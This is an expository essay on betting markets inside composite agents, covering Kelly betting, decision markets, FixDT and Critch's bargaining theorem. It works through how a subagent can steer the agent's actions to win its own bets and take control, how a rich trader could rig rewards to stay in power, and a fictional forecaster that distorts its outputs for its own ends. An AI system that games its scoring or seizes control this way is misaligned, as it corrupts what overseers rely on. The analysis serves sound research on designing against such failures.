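# Subagents that win internal bets by steering the actions they bet on

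## Betting for influence inside a composite agent

A composite agent is an agent whose choices come from several subagents, each with its own beliefs and sometimes its own goals. Committees and firms fit this description, and theorists also apply it to a single mind or to a computer program that pools several models of the world. The subagents will disagree, but the whole agent can take only one action at a time, so it needs a way to combine their opinions. One proposal is to let the subagents bet. Each stakes its share of an internal currency on its predictions, and gains or loses influence over the whole agent as those predictions turn out right or wrong. The scheme works very well if no subagent steers, which means using its existing influence over the choice of action to make its own bets win or to stop anyone from testing them. If a subagent does steer, the scheme can fail badly.

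When subagents disagree, a market takes account of who has been right before, unlike a vote or a plain average of their opinions. It needs only their stakes and, later, the outcomes, so no supervisor has to understand their reasoning. This makes a market attractive for combining forecasters that have little in common. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, argued for markets of learning programs partly on these grounds, pointing to the Netflix challenge, where simple pools of dissimilar methods seemed to outdo individually designed models.

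In a simple example, a composite agent with two subagents, A and B, must repeatedly choose between two actions, x and y. Each subagent's weight, or share of influence, equals its share of the wealth in the internal market. At first, A and B bet only on whether it will rain, which neither action affects.

### From stakes to Bayes' rule

Scale the currency so that total wealth is 1. Subagent i has weight wᵢ and gives outcome o the probability pᵢ(o). Suppose that every subagent stakes all it owns, spread over the possible outcomes in proportion to its beliefs, so that i puts wᵢ pᵢ(o) on outcome o. The stakes on o then add up to

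m(o) = Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(o),

the weighted average of the subagents' probabilities. This is also the market price of o. The whole pool of 1 goes to those who backed the actual outcome, so a claim to 1 if o happens costs m(o). Each unit staked on o returns 1/m(o), and after o happens the new weight of subagent i is

wᵢ′ = wᵢ pᵢ(o) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(o).

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, has the same form. It multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Here the hypothesis is that subagent i has the right model, its prior probability is wᵢ, and the market price corresponds to the overall probability of the evidence. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) matches the two formulas term by term and treats a bettor's bankroll and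 its credibility as one quantity.

Each subagent stakes all its wealth, but it loses everything only if the actual outcome is one to which it gave a probability of zero, because it puts some money on every outcome it considers possible. This is a form of Kelly betting, after John Kelly, who showed in 1956 that at fair odds, whatever those odds are, a bettor does best to divide its money in proportion to its own probabilities. Doing so maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and so gives the fastest compound growth over many bets. If subagent i puts a fraction b(o) of its wealth on each outcome o, it ends with wᵢ b(o)/m(o) when o happens. The expected logarithm of that is Σ pᵢ(o) ln b(o), plus terms that do not depend on b, and the sum is largest when b equals pᵢ.

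Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derive the same price and update from the more familiar net form of the rule, in which a bettor with probability p facing a lower price m spends the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on the event. They assume that bettors take the price as given and ignore their own effect on it. This assumption is hard to justify when two self-interested subagents each hold half the money, because each could often do better by staking less than the rule prescribes. A designer can avoid this problem by building the staking rule into the subagents, but they would then no longer choose their stakes out of self-interest, as traders in a market do.

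The link between winnings, influence and Bayes' rule is specific to Kelly bettors, and other ways of betting pool opinions differently. Storkey shows that bettors who care only about expected money and cannot go into debt stake everything on the single outcome they think most underpriced. With many such bettors of equal wealth and a yes-or-no question, the price settles at the median of their beliefs. Bettors with a certain exponential utility function ignore their own wealth when they decide what to buy, so past winnings give them no extra influence on the price.

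To an outsider, A and B together look like one Kelly bettor with their combined wealth and their weighted average belief, because their stakes add. The hypotheses of a single Bayesian reasoner can likewise be described as subagents betting with one another. The subagents do not need to share a goal. Andrew Critch has proved that an efficient bargain between parties with different beliefs and aims must shift priority among them in a similar way.

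### Two forecasters and the weather

Suppose A gives rain a probability of 0.9 every day and B gives it 0.3. They start with equal weights, so the first price of rain is 0.6.

| | Before the first bet | After rain | After a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's weight | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| B's weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| A's odds against B | 1 | 3 | 1/7 |
| Next price of rain | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

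Rain multiplies A's odds against B by 0.9/0.3 = 3. A dry day multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. These factors are the same every day, whatever the current weights. If it in fact rains on 30% of days, the typical daily factor is the geometric average,

3^0.3 × (1/7)^0.7 ≈ 0.36.

After ten days, three of them wet, A's odds are about 1 to 30,500. The geometric average is the right one because the factors multiply. Their ordinary average, 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7, is exactly 1, but this hides the fact that A's odds fall toward zero in nearly every run of weather, because a few unusually wet runs raise the average.

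The composite agent has learned over those ten days because money moved between its subagents, even though neither subagent has learned anything. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs chosen at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds in which the event had happened 10 times, wealth peaked among bettors with beliefs near two thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started by treating every frequency of the event as equally likely.

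They also prove a guarantee that does not depend on any true frequency. Measure a forecaster's error by its log loss, the sum over rounds of −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. Let L be the market's total and Lᵢ that of subagent i. Multiplying up the updates, i's final wealth is its starting wealth wᵢ times e^(L − Lᵢ). No one can own more than the total of 1, so

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

If the two subagents start with equal weights, the composite agent's total log loss is never more than ln 2 (about 0.69) above that of the better subagent. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary picks.

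When forecasters make similar predictions, however, weights take many rounds to show which is better, so a composite agent that hands over control based on a few rounds is partly rewarding luck. In one of Beuoy's simulations, two models forecast a volleyball-like game in which each side had a true 50% chance of winning any point, and the mistaken model put one side's chance at 53%. After 100 points, the correct model's average share of the wealth had risen from 50% to only 52.1%. Beuoy also compared betting wealth with the usual average scores as a way to identify the correct model, across 110 pairings of a correct model with a mistaken one. After a single game, wealth was better in 50 pairings and worse in 46. After 25 games, with wealth carried over from each game to the next, it was better in 76 and worse in 3.

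### Scores, conditional bets and markets that choose

A proper scoring rule rewards a lone forecaster so that it can't expect to do better than by reporting what it believes. In the notation of *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), S(P, Q) is the reward that a forecaster expects from reporting P when it believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the maximum. The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln p(o), the logarithm of the probability reported for the actual outcome. If B believes that rain has a probability of 0.3, it expects −0.61 from saying so, −0.69 from reporting 0.5, and −1.64 from copying A's 0.9. The first figure exceeds the last by 1.03, and e^(−1.03) is 0.36, the factor by which A's odds shrank. Kelly betting applies the logarithmic rule in a market,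 where each bettor's weight records its accumulated score. Some authors write scores as penalties to minimise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) does this, and traces proper scoring to Brier's search in 1950 for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

To choose between actions x and y, a composite agent needs forecasts of what would follow from each, and conditional bets supply them. A conditional bet counts only if a named action is taken; otherwise the market cancels it and refunds the stakes. *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides by the economist Robin Hanson, shows how to build one from ordinary claims. A bettor splits a dollar into two tickets, one worth a dollar if the agent takes x and the other worth a dollar if it takes y. The bettor then uses only the x ticket to buy claims on "x and success", which pay a dollar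 each if the agent takes x and succeeds. If the agent takes y, those claims are worthless, but the y ticket pays back the dollar. When a claim on "x and success" costs 30 cents and an x ticket costs 50 cents, the implied probability of success given x is 30/50, or 0.6.

A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each possible action, whose prices are used to choose the action. A decision rule turns forecasts or prices into that choice. The obvious rule is to take the action with the highest price. If success has a price of 0.6 given x and 0.5 given y, the agent takes x and everyone who bet on y gets a refund. Most internal markets would have few bettors, so there may be no trades. Hanson's remedy is the market scoring rule, under which anyone may replace the current forecast and receive the new forecast's score minus the old one's.

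Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to run a government this way. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and speculators would bet on it, under the motto "vote values, but bet beliefs". Hanson explains in *Futarchy* that the market would give two estimates of welfare, one conditional on adopting a proposed policy and the other on rejecting it. The policy would become law when the first estimate was clearly higher. A composite agent whose subagents agree on what counts as success but not on how to achieve it is in much the same position as Hanson's voters.

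Logical inductors apply the betting picture to mathematics, where uncertainty comes from unfinished calculations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner whose probabilities are prices in a simulated market, where a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The traders are programs and need not be Kelly bettors. The reasoner must set its prices so that no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner that priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once a proof had appeared. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can meet this standard, but their construction is far too slow for practical use.

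### Bettors who leave the outcome alone

Treating a subagent's weight as a measure of its skill assumes that the subagents do not affect what they bet on. So does the definition of a proper scoring rule. In S(P, Q), the forecaster varies its report P while Q stays fixed, and the inequality does not cover a forecaster who can also change Q. Hanson's slides list moral hazard as a potential problem of conditional markets but defer it to another talk.

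A market can still work when outcomes depend on the betting. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would rush to buy it at any lower price and rush to sell it at 50 cents or more. To solve this, they require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that between buying and selling there is a price at which the trader does neither. This keeps prices coherent when an outcome depends on a price, but it doesn't address a bettor that can influence the outcome directly.

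The guarantee of Beygelzimer and colleagues still holds with such a bettor, since it covers outcomes that an adversary picks, but it limits only the error of the composite agent's forecasts on the history that actually occurs. If A can make that history match its own predictions, A really is the better forecaster of it, and the weights move to A as the formula requires. A cannot affect rain, so a forecast of 0.9 ruined it within days. The same two forecasts have a very different result when the event depends on whether the agent takes x or y and A has more influence over that choice.

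## How control over actions turns into winnings

Let A and B now bet on the agent's own next action. The event is that the agent takes x. A gives it a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3, the same forecasts they gave for rain, and the rules for stakes and payouts stay as they were. If A has weight w, the price of the event is

m = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w.

Unlike the weather, the event now depends on the price. The decision rule determines how, and two simple rules give very different results.

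### An agent that does what it expects to do

Suppose the agent takes x when the price exceeds 1/2 and y otherwise. The price exceeds 1/2 exactly when A holds more than a third of the wealth. With equal weights, the price starts at 0.6, so the agent takes x and A's odds against B triple, as they would after a rainy day. The price rises to 0.75, so the agent takes x again, and A's odds keep tripling every round. If A starts with a third of the wealth or less, the agent takes y, A's odds fall to a seventh of their previous value every round, and the price falls toward B's 0.3.

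| A's weight at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The second and third rows differ by one hundredth of the wealth. Both subagents know the same things about the world, so their early weight determines the outcome, and skill plays no part.

The winnings also give A influence over unrelated questions. Suppose that the agent chooses between x and y twice every morning, and that A and B settle a bet on rain every evening, in a place where it rains on 30% of days. When they bet only on the weather, A's odds were about 1 to 30,500 after ten days, three of them wet. The two morning bets multiply A's odds by 9 each day, so the odds now grow by a factor of 9/7 on a dry day and 27 on a wet one. After the same ten days, they are about 114,000 to 1. The composite agent then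 expects rain with a probability of almost 0.9 every day, although it rains on only 30% of days.

So far both subagents have bet according to their beliefs, but each could do better by exaggerating. If only A exaggerates, declaring a probability of 1, it needs just 29% of the wealth to push the price above 1/2. If only B exaggerates, declaring 0 when the two have equal wealth, the price drops to 0.45, the agent takes y, and A is left with a tenth as much wealth as B. If both declare these extremes, the price of x equals A's share of the wealth. The market is then a majority vote weighted by wealth, in which the subagent with more than half chooses the action and takes everything the other owns.

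### An agent that copies its own price

Now suppose that the agent takes x with a probability equal to the price. A's new weight is 0.9w/m if the agent takes x and 0.1w/(1 − m) if it takes y, so its expected value is

m × 0.9w/m + (1 − m) × 0.1w/(1 − m) = 0.9w + 0.1w = w.

On average, A gains nothing. From equal weights, A's weight has a 60% chance of rising to 0.75 and a 40% chance of falling to 0.125, so its expected value is still 0.5. For any starting weight and any pair of forecasts, A's expected weight equals its starting weight.

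A's weight changes in every round unless one subagent owns everything, even though its average stays constant. The weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its present value. By a standard theorem, a martingale confined between 0 and 1 must converge, and this one can converge only to 0 or 1. Since the average never changes, A's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting weight, so a subagent that starts with 5% of the wealth has a 5% chance of ending up in sole control.

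The chance of any given sequence of actions is A's starting weight times the chance that A's forecasts give it, plus B's starting weight times the chance that B's forecasts give it. So the agent behaves exactly as if someone had picked A or B at random before the first round and made the agent follow that subagent's probabilities forever. If A wins, the agent takes x in 90% of rounds, and if B wins, in 30%. The winner has a perfect record either way, because its forecast matches the frequency of what happened. Someone who had only that record could not distinguish the result from forecasting skill. The winner also pulls ahead quickly. Ten rounds with nine x's, which are typical if A is the eventual winner, put A's odds at about 2,800 to 1.

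One formula covers both decision rules. Let r be the chance that the agent takes x when the price is m, and let p be A's forecast. The expected change in A's weight over one round is

w(p − m)(r − m) / (m(1 − m)).

A bets above the price m and pushes the agent's response r in the same direction. Because p − m is positive, A gains on average whenever r exceeds m.

### Which fixed points a market can learn

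Overshooting is also central to FixDT, or fixed-point decision theory, an approach in which an agent's actions follow its beliefs. Abram Demski set it out in the essay *FixDT* (2023), with the example of a robot whose motor responds to the probability the robot assigns to the motor being on. A hypothesis in FixDT is a function that takes the probability the agent assigns to an event and returns how likely the event would then be. The agent must settle on a fixed point, a probability that the function returns unchanged, because any other belief would make itself inaccurate. If there are several fixed points, the agent should pick the one with the highest expected utility. With a switch at 1/2, firmly believing in either x or y makes it happen, so the agent chooses its action by choosing which to believe in.

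Demski points out a difficulty: the agent must first learn which fixed points exist, but it observes only outcomes, never probabilities. A market can therefore reward a hypothesis only for pushing the price toward the actual outcome. A fixed point is attracting if, when the price is near it, the true chance is even nearer. Hypotheses that push the price toward such a point make money on average, so a market can probably learn it. Near a repelling fixed point, the true chance is further from the point than the price is, so hypotheses that push the price toward the point lose money. Demski gives a heuristic argument for this but no proof.

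A reviewer of the essay illustrated the contrast with two response curves. One amplifies any departure from 1/2, which makes 0 and 1 attracting, and the other damps it, which makes 0 and 1 repelling. The table applies both curves to the running example, with A and B at equal weights and a price of 0.60.

| How the action responds to the price | Chance of x | A's expected weight after one round |
|---|---|---|
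| Switch at 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Amplified | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Copied | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Damped | 0.50 | 0.44 |

In the boundary case, the actuator copies the price, taking x with exactly that probability. Every probability is then a fixed point, but none is attracting or repelling, as Demski points out. No hypothesis can expect to profit by moving the price, because the true chance moves with it, so the weights change only by luck. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) adds a slight bias toward one value to this copying rule, and any such bias, however small, leaves only one fixed point. In the running example, suppose the chance of x moves 15% of the way from the price toward 0.95. A's expected weight after one round then rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and every later round also favours A. Copying therefore keeps the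 betting fair only if the actuator has no bias at all.

A fixed point can be learnable without being good. In one of Demski's examples, a news network forecasts bank runs as honestly as it can, but its forecasts frighten depositors, and about 5% more runs happen than it forecasts. The reporters raise their forecasts to correct for this, and the number of runs rises again. The network's executives then ask for forecasts 10% below the honest figure, but viewers can learn to add the 10% back. Another remedy is to build actuators that shift the agent's probabilities toward better outcomes before acting on them, so that only good actions are fixed points. Demski objects that the actuator then has to judge which outcomes are better, and might as well make the whole decision.

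A hypothesis can also hide a fixed point without losing money. Suppose A models the switch exactly, while B always puts the true chance of x at half its price. If the switch is steep and B has more than two thirds of the weight, the only price consistent with their combined view is zero, so the agent never takes x. At that price, A and B agree that x won't happen, so B never loses money for its false prediction about what would happen at a higher price. Demski compares this to the futarchy exploit, in which a bettor avoids a test by making an action look bad enough that the agent never takes it.

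The reviewer was more optimistic and sketched a case where learning works. An agent watches two devices, one that it controls and one that is a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. With the amplifying curve, the device it controls soon shows a bias toward what the agent expects, and the coin doesn't. The history therefore supports the right hypothesis, and the agent can pick a fixed point that uses its control. With the damping curve, there is only one fixed point, so the agent has no choice to make. The reviewer saw little harm in restricting the agent to attracting fixed points. That seems reasonable when a designer can choose the actuators, as with a robot's motor, but the news network could not choose its depositors.

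Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, builds on FixDT in *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026). In his example, a runner thinks that training gives a 36% chance of winning a race and not training gives 4%, and puts the chance of training at 25%. The overall chance of winning is then 12%. If the runner insists on a 28% chance of winning, raising the chance of training to 75% makes the beliefs consistent again. Evidence fixes the first two figures but not the third, because whatever chance of training the runner believes in becomes the actual chance. Ngo therefore proposes pushing the belief in winning gently upward, which could raise the chance of training close to 1 while barely changing the rest. Such an agent could still get stuck, because it cannot jump to the best fixed point as a FixDT agent would. The runner can choose to train because evidence does not counteract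 a push on beliefs about the agent's own actions, and subagent A exploits the same freedom.

### A rival that foresees the choice

B could avoid losing to A by betting on x too, once it has studied the decision rule or noticed that the agent keeps taking x. If B also bets 0.9, the price is 0.9, both subagents get back what they staked, and the weights stop changing. In general, when the agent takes x, A's odds grow by a factor of 0.9/q, where q is B's forecast. A therefore profits from controlling the action only while B doesn't know what the agent will choose.

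This answers part of the worry, but B does not recover what it has already lost. If it catches on after three rounds, it keeps 1/28 of the wealth from then on, and A keeps the other 27/28 because B misread the agent for those three rounds. B's change of mind also makes x more likely, because the same bet that expresses its prediction counts toward the price. While A holds between a third and five ninths of the wealth, B can still prevent x, and make money, by betting low enough. If it bets 0.9 instead, it helps to bring about an action it may oppose. Above five ninths, A's stake alone keeps the price over 1/2, so B must either lose money or bet high on x too.

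A can also make its choices hard to predict. Suppose that in each round A privately tosses a coin to decide whether to back x or y, then assigns its choice a probability of 0.9. If B has to bet without seeing A's stake, its best forecast is 0.5. With w as A's weight, the price of x is then 0.5 + 0.4w when A backs x and 0.5 − 0.4w when A backs y, so the switch rule selects A's choice however small w is. The ratio of A's wealth to B's grows by a factor of 1.8 per round, which takes A from 1% of the total wealth to more than half in eight rounds. B could prevent this by watching the price and betting again before the market closes. While A's share of the wealth is still small, B could also back one of the actions firmly, though B would then be steering the action too.

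### Whether the winner predicted anything

A has predictive merit if merit means agreement with what happened, even though it seems natural to say that A gained control without any. A said that the agent would probably take x, and the agent did. Under the copying rule, A's probabilities may even have been perfectly calibrated.

A better test is whether the forecast would have been right if the subagent had lacked influence. The test leaves out A's stake, runs the decision rule on the remaining bets, and scores A's forecast against the result. With only B left, the price of x is 0.3, so under the switch rule the agent takes y and A's forecast of 0.9 is badly wrong. Under the copying rule, the agent takes x with a probability of 0.3, which gives A an expected logarithmic score of −1.64 and B a score of −0.61. They would get the same scores for forecasting rain in a place where it falls on 30%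 of days, because A's bet no longer affects the action, although B's still does.

B also does badly when its own stake is left out. The price is then 0.9, the agent takes x, and B's forecast of 0.3 looks poor. Neither subagent forecasts well without its own influence on the action. This seems like the right result, since each was in effect predicting what it would make the agent do.

An entry on the online forum LessWrong, *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, makes a similar distinction. It defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that makes itself more likely by being made. A forecast of tomorrow's sunrise would pass the test, but it isn't self-fulfilling because it doesn't affect the sunrise. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (Sempere, 2020) quotes a mathematical argument that distinguishes between a published election forecast matching the result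 after voters react to it and the forecast leaving the winner unchanged. The argument shows that some forecast always does both, but others may do only the first. If a pollster published one of those, the forecast would be exactly right, but the other candidate would have won without it.

The test can miss subagents that control an action jointly. Suppose a third subagent, C, also bets 0.9 on x, and that A and C hold 40% of the wealth each and B holds 20%. Leaving out A alone gives a price of 0.7, so the agent still takes x and A passes. C passes for the same reason. Their joint control shows up only when both are left out. A designer would therefore have to test coalitions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of subagents. The test is also much harder to apply when the bets are about an action's consequences, because the agent can calculate that it would have taken y without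 A, but it never sees how y would have turned out.

A belief that fails the test can still be useful. Ngo describes a former alcoholic who builds an identity around being sober, which serves as a commitment not to drink again. The belief "I will stay sober" may be true only because the person holds it, but it is still well worth holding. However, a subagent that supplies such a belief has shown no special knowledge of the world, so its success is no reason to let it set the agent's forecasts of rain.

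### Traders that also bid for actions

Another model by Ngo has separate markets for prediction and control. Internal traders bet on the agent's future sensory experiences, bid in an auction to control its actions for a fixed number of steps, and vote on which states have value. They earn money from accurate predictions and from actions that lead to reward or raise the agent's expected future value. They spend it on bids, votes and computation, and traders that do similar computations can save money by merging. Ngo offered the model as a rough combination of other people's ideas. Traders pay for control with the same currency they win by predicting, so they have an obvious opportunity to profit by steering the agent toward outcomes they have bet on.

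One reader soon pointed out that a trader that takes an action and moves the market at the same time might extract a lot of extra money and gain outsized control. Another argued that if traders profit from accurate predictions and can also control the agent, their best strategy is to create as much chaos as possible that only they can predict. A's private coin works this way. In Ngo's model, the trader would have to win an auction before it could cause the chaos, so a designer would need to know whether the trader's profits from prediction exceed its bid.

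A third objection was that a rich trader could use its votes to make reward very easy to get, and then keep collecting it. Ngo answered that something like this happens to people who join cults and then look for evidence that the cult is right, so a model of minds should make it unlikely without ruling it out. When asked how real agents mostly avoid it, Ngo gave three reasons. First, if rewards become easy, other traders will bid more for control of the actions, so the rich trader has to reward something that only it can achieve. Second, votes should have diminishing returns, so that a trader with a hundred times the money does not get a hundred times the reward. Third, other traders can still earn by predicting observations. A rich trader could try to cut off that income by keeping the agent somewhere dark where nothing happens, but the others would vote to give this a low value, so it would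 work only for a trader that already held much of the wealth.

The critic accepted the point about votes, though noted that diminishing returns would also slow down good new ideas. The critic doubted the point about bidding, because a rich trader could reward an easy task that every trader can do perfectly, outbid the others for it, and use the proceeds to stay in power forever. The running example supports this objection. After three rounds under the switch rule, B has less than 4% of the wealth and cannot bid more than that, however much it expects to earn, so competition limits A only while its rivals can afford to bid against it. The critic thought the only real solutions were to make the agent occasionally explore at random or to give money to other traders at random, and disliked both.

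The critic also argued that real learning depends on some ground-truth reward that the traders cannot vote on. Ngo would represent this as a subsidy to particular traders. Humans, for example, seem to have a built-in detector of social status, which could be modeled as a trader that receives a steady income for tracking status. Such a subsidy would keep a rival solvent whatever the richest trader did, but the designer would have to decide in advance which traders should get one.

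Demski described a related danger in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a forecasting system that is meant only to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world. In a passage that Sempere quotes, the narrator addresses "a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically" within the system. The cluster sometimes distorts the system's outputs for its own purposes, but the learning algorithm keeps it because the useful information it produces more than makes up for the accuracy lost. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real systems, but the arithmetic of the running example allows for the same thing. Where it rains on 30% of days, B's skill multiplies its odds against A by about 2.8 on a typical day. B could place a bet every day that cuts its odds by a factor of 2.5, purely to sway an action, and still grow richer. A designer therefore cannot assume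 that subagents that forecast well will leave the agent's actions alone.

Other passages from the story describe two opposite incentives. A predictor favours a terrible future because it is a reliable one, while people who can disrupt a working prediction market have an incentive to do so, even by flooding the streets with jelly beans. Which incentive a subagent has depends on how it gains influence. Suppose a lone forecaster receives the logarithmic score and the agent takes an action with whatever probability the forecaster states. The forecaster averages −0.67 if it says 0.6 and −0.33 if it says 0.9, so it gains by making the agent predictable. A subagent in a market is rewarded relative to its rivals, so it gains nothing from an action that everyone foresees. It does best when it can predict the agent's behaviour but its rivals cannot.

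## Scoring observations, not the agent's own actions

A designer could keep subagent A from winning control in this way by not scoring bets on the agent's own actions. A bargaining theorem in Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) supports this choice. It describes how a machine should act for two owners who want different things and disagree about how the world works. Influence shifts toward the owner who better predicts what the machine observes, and an owner gains no influence by predicting what the machine does.

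### What two owners would agree to

In Critch's setup, the machine's owners, called players, choose its policy before it starts. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. The players look for a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other. Each player judges policies by its own beliefs.

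In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake evenly gives each of them 20. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, although neither cares about the colour.

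A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities cannot make the bet. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, and splits the cake if her weight is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break a tie, but Critch shows that one player's expected utility would then be at most 20. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that fixed weights are enough when everyone has the same beliefs, but they fail for Alice and Bob because their beliefs differ.

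Critch's theorem gives the rule for moving the weights. Suppose the machine has taken actions a and made observations o. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, at every step, the machine chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ P₁(o | do(a)) E₁ + w₂ P₂(o | do(a)) E₂.

Here Eⱼ is the utility that player j expects if the machine takes the action and then follows the rest of the policy. The rule works backward recursively from the last step, because the best action now depends on what the machine will do later. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's utility has a weight of 0.9 and Bob's has a weight of 0.1. Giving Alice everything scores 27, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. The players still have to bargain over the starting weights, since a machine that ignores Bob completely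 is also Pareto optimal.

The notation do(a), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that someone set the actions to a rather than just observing them. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farm sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who finds the sprinkler running learns about the season, and so about how much rain to expect, but someone who turns it on does not. Calculating the effect of turning it on involves writing the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its causes, and deleting the sprinkler's factor. Critch deletes the factors for the machine's actions in the same way. The remaining factors give each player's view of how the world starts, how it responds to the actions, and what the machine then observes.

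### Why the actions drop out

Critch's proof treats the two players as one imaginary decision-maker. Because the machine can choose randomly between policies, every Pareto optimal policy maximizes w₁ times Alice's expected utility plus w₂ times Bob's, each calculated from that player's initial beliefs. A single decision-maker would maximize the same sum if it thought a coin flip had already picked either Alice, with probability w₁, or Bob, with probability w₂, as the player who was right about the world and whose utility counted. It would update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities are the shifting weights.

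The probability that player j gives to a whole history is Pⱼ(o | do(a)) times the policy's probabilities for the machine's actions. Alice and Bob both know the policy, so they agree on the action probabilities, which cancel when the players are compared. Critch doesn't need to ban bets on the machine's actions because the players don't disagree about how likely those actions are. The weights stopped moving for the same reason when B learned to bet 0.9 on x, like A. In a real internal market, some subagents may not know the decision rule or see the others' stakes, so the designer has to leave the actions out of the scoring deliberately, by using pᵢ(o | do(a)) in place of pᵢ(o) in the usual weight update.

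When A and B bet only on whether the agent will take x, scoring only observations leaves nothing to score, so equal weights stay equal however often the agent takes x. If A and B also bet on rain every evening, only the rain bets count, and after ten days with three wet ones A's odds against B are 1 to 30,500 instead of 114,000 to 1. A also stops gaining from its private coin, which only made the agent's choice hard for B to predict. A can't get around the rule by betting that the agent's diary will record x, because everyone is sure of that once the agent has taken x.

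However, the record of actions must be complete. Suppose it includes only that the agent took x, but A also decides which hand the agent uses, and a camera later shows the hand. The hand then counts as an observation. If A picks the hand with its private coin, A's odds again grow by a factor of 1.8 per round. Critch's model avoids this by assuming a clear boundary between the machine and its environment, an assumption Critch considers unsuitable for machines that someone might copy or simulate.

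### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, arrived at the same rule by studying imitation. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns to predict the expert from many past games, without learning what the expert knew, and then has to play in the expert's place.

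The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this choice, as it would on a choice by the expert, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

The model is now certain of the prize, and it would have been equally certain if it had picked box 2. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the probability of the choice drops out of both the numerator and the denominator:

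P(prize in 1 | do(opens 1)) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2.

This is correct, because a random pick reveals nothing about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken certainty a self-delusion.

They also tried both methods on a gambling problem with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that conditions on its own pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, against any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull doesn't pay, the odds fall by a factor of 3, so even after a loss they are twice as high as before the pull.

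Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 always the best. When the model conditioned on its actions, one run pulled only arm 3 from the third round on and won 5 of its 20 pulls, a second mostly pulled arm 2, and the third found arm 1. When the model treated its actions as interventions, all three runs were mostly pulling arm 1 by the end. Six runs are too few to show how often the delusion does harm, but the factor of 6 explains how it happens.

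The deluded model works like the agent that copies its own price. Each hypothesis about the best arm is a subagent that predicts the agent's next pull, and the agent samples its action from their weighted forecast. When the market paid out on the action, the weights of A and B drifted until one subagent had all the weight. If the market doesn't pay out on the action, the agent still takes x with probability 0.6 each round, but the weights stay at 0.5 until an observation changes them. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and then acts on it.

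Using the rule requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the model's certainty after its choice would be justified, and Ortega and colleagues show that the do() calculation gives a probability of 1 in that case.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied a different remedy in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. In their example, a model learns from a trader who always makes a profit because he knows which way a stock will move. When the model trades on its own, it expects a profit whatever it does, but it loses half the time. They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions and their results removes this delusion. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model that retrains on large amounts of its own text will only confirm its delusions. The two results are compatible because trading gives the model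 new information from outside, which its own text does not. A market that pays out on both actions and observations also gets outside feedback, but this may be too weak, just as each loss in the gambling problem undid only part of the gain from the pull.
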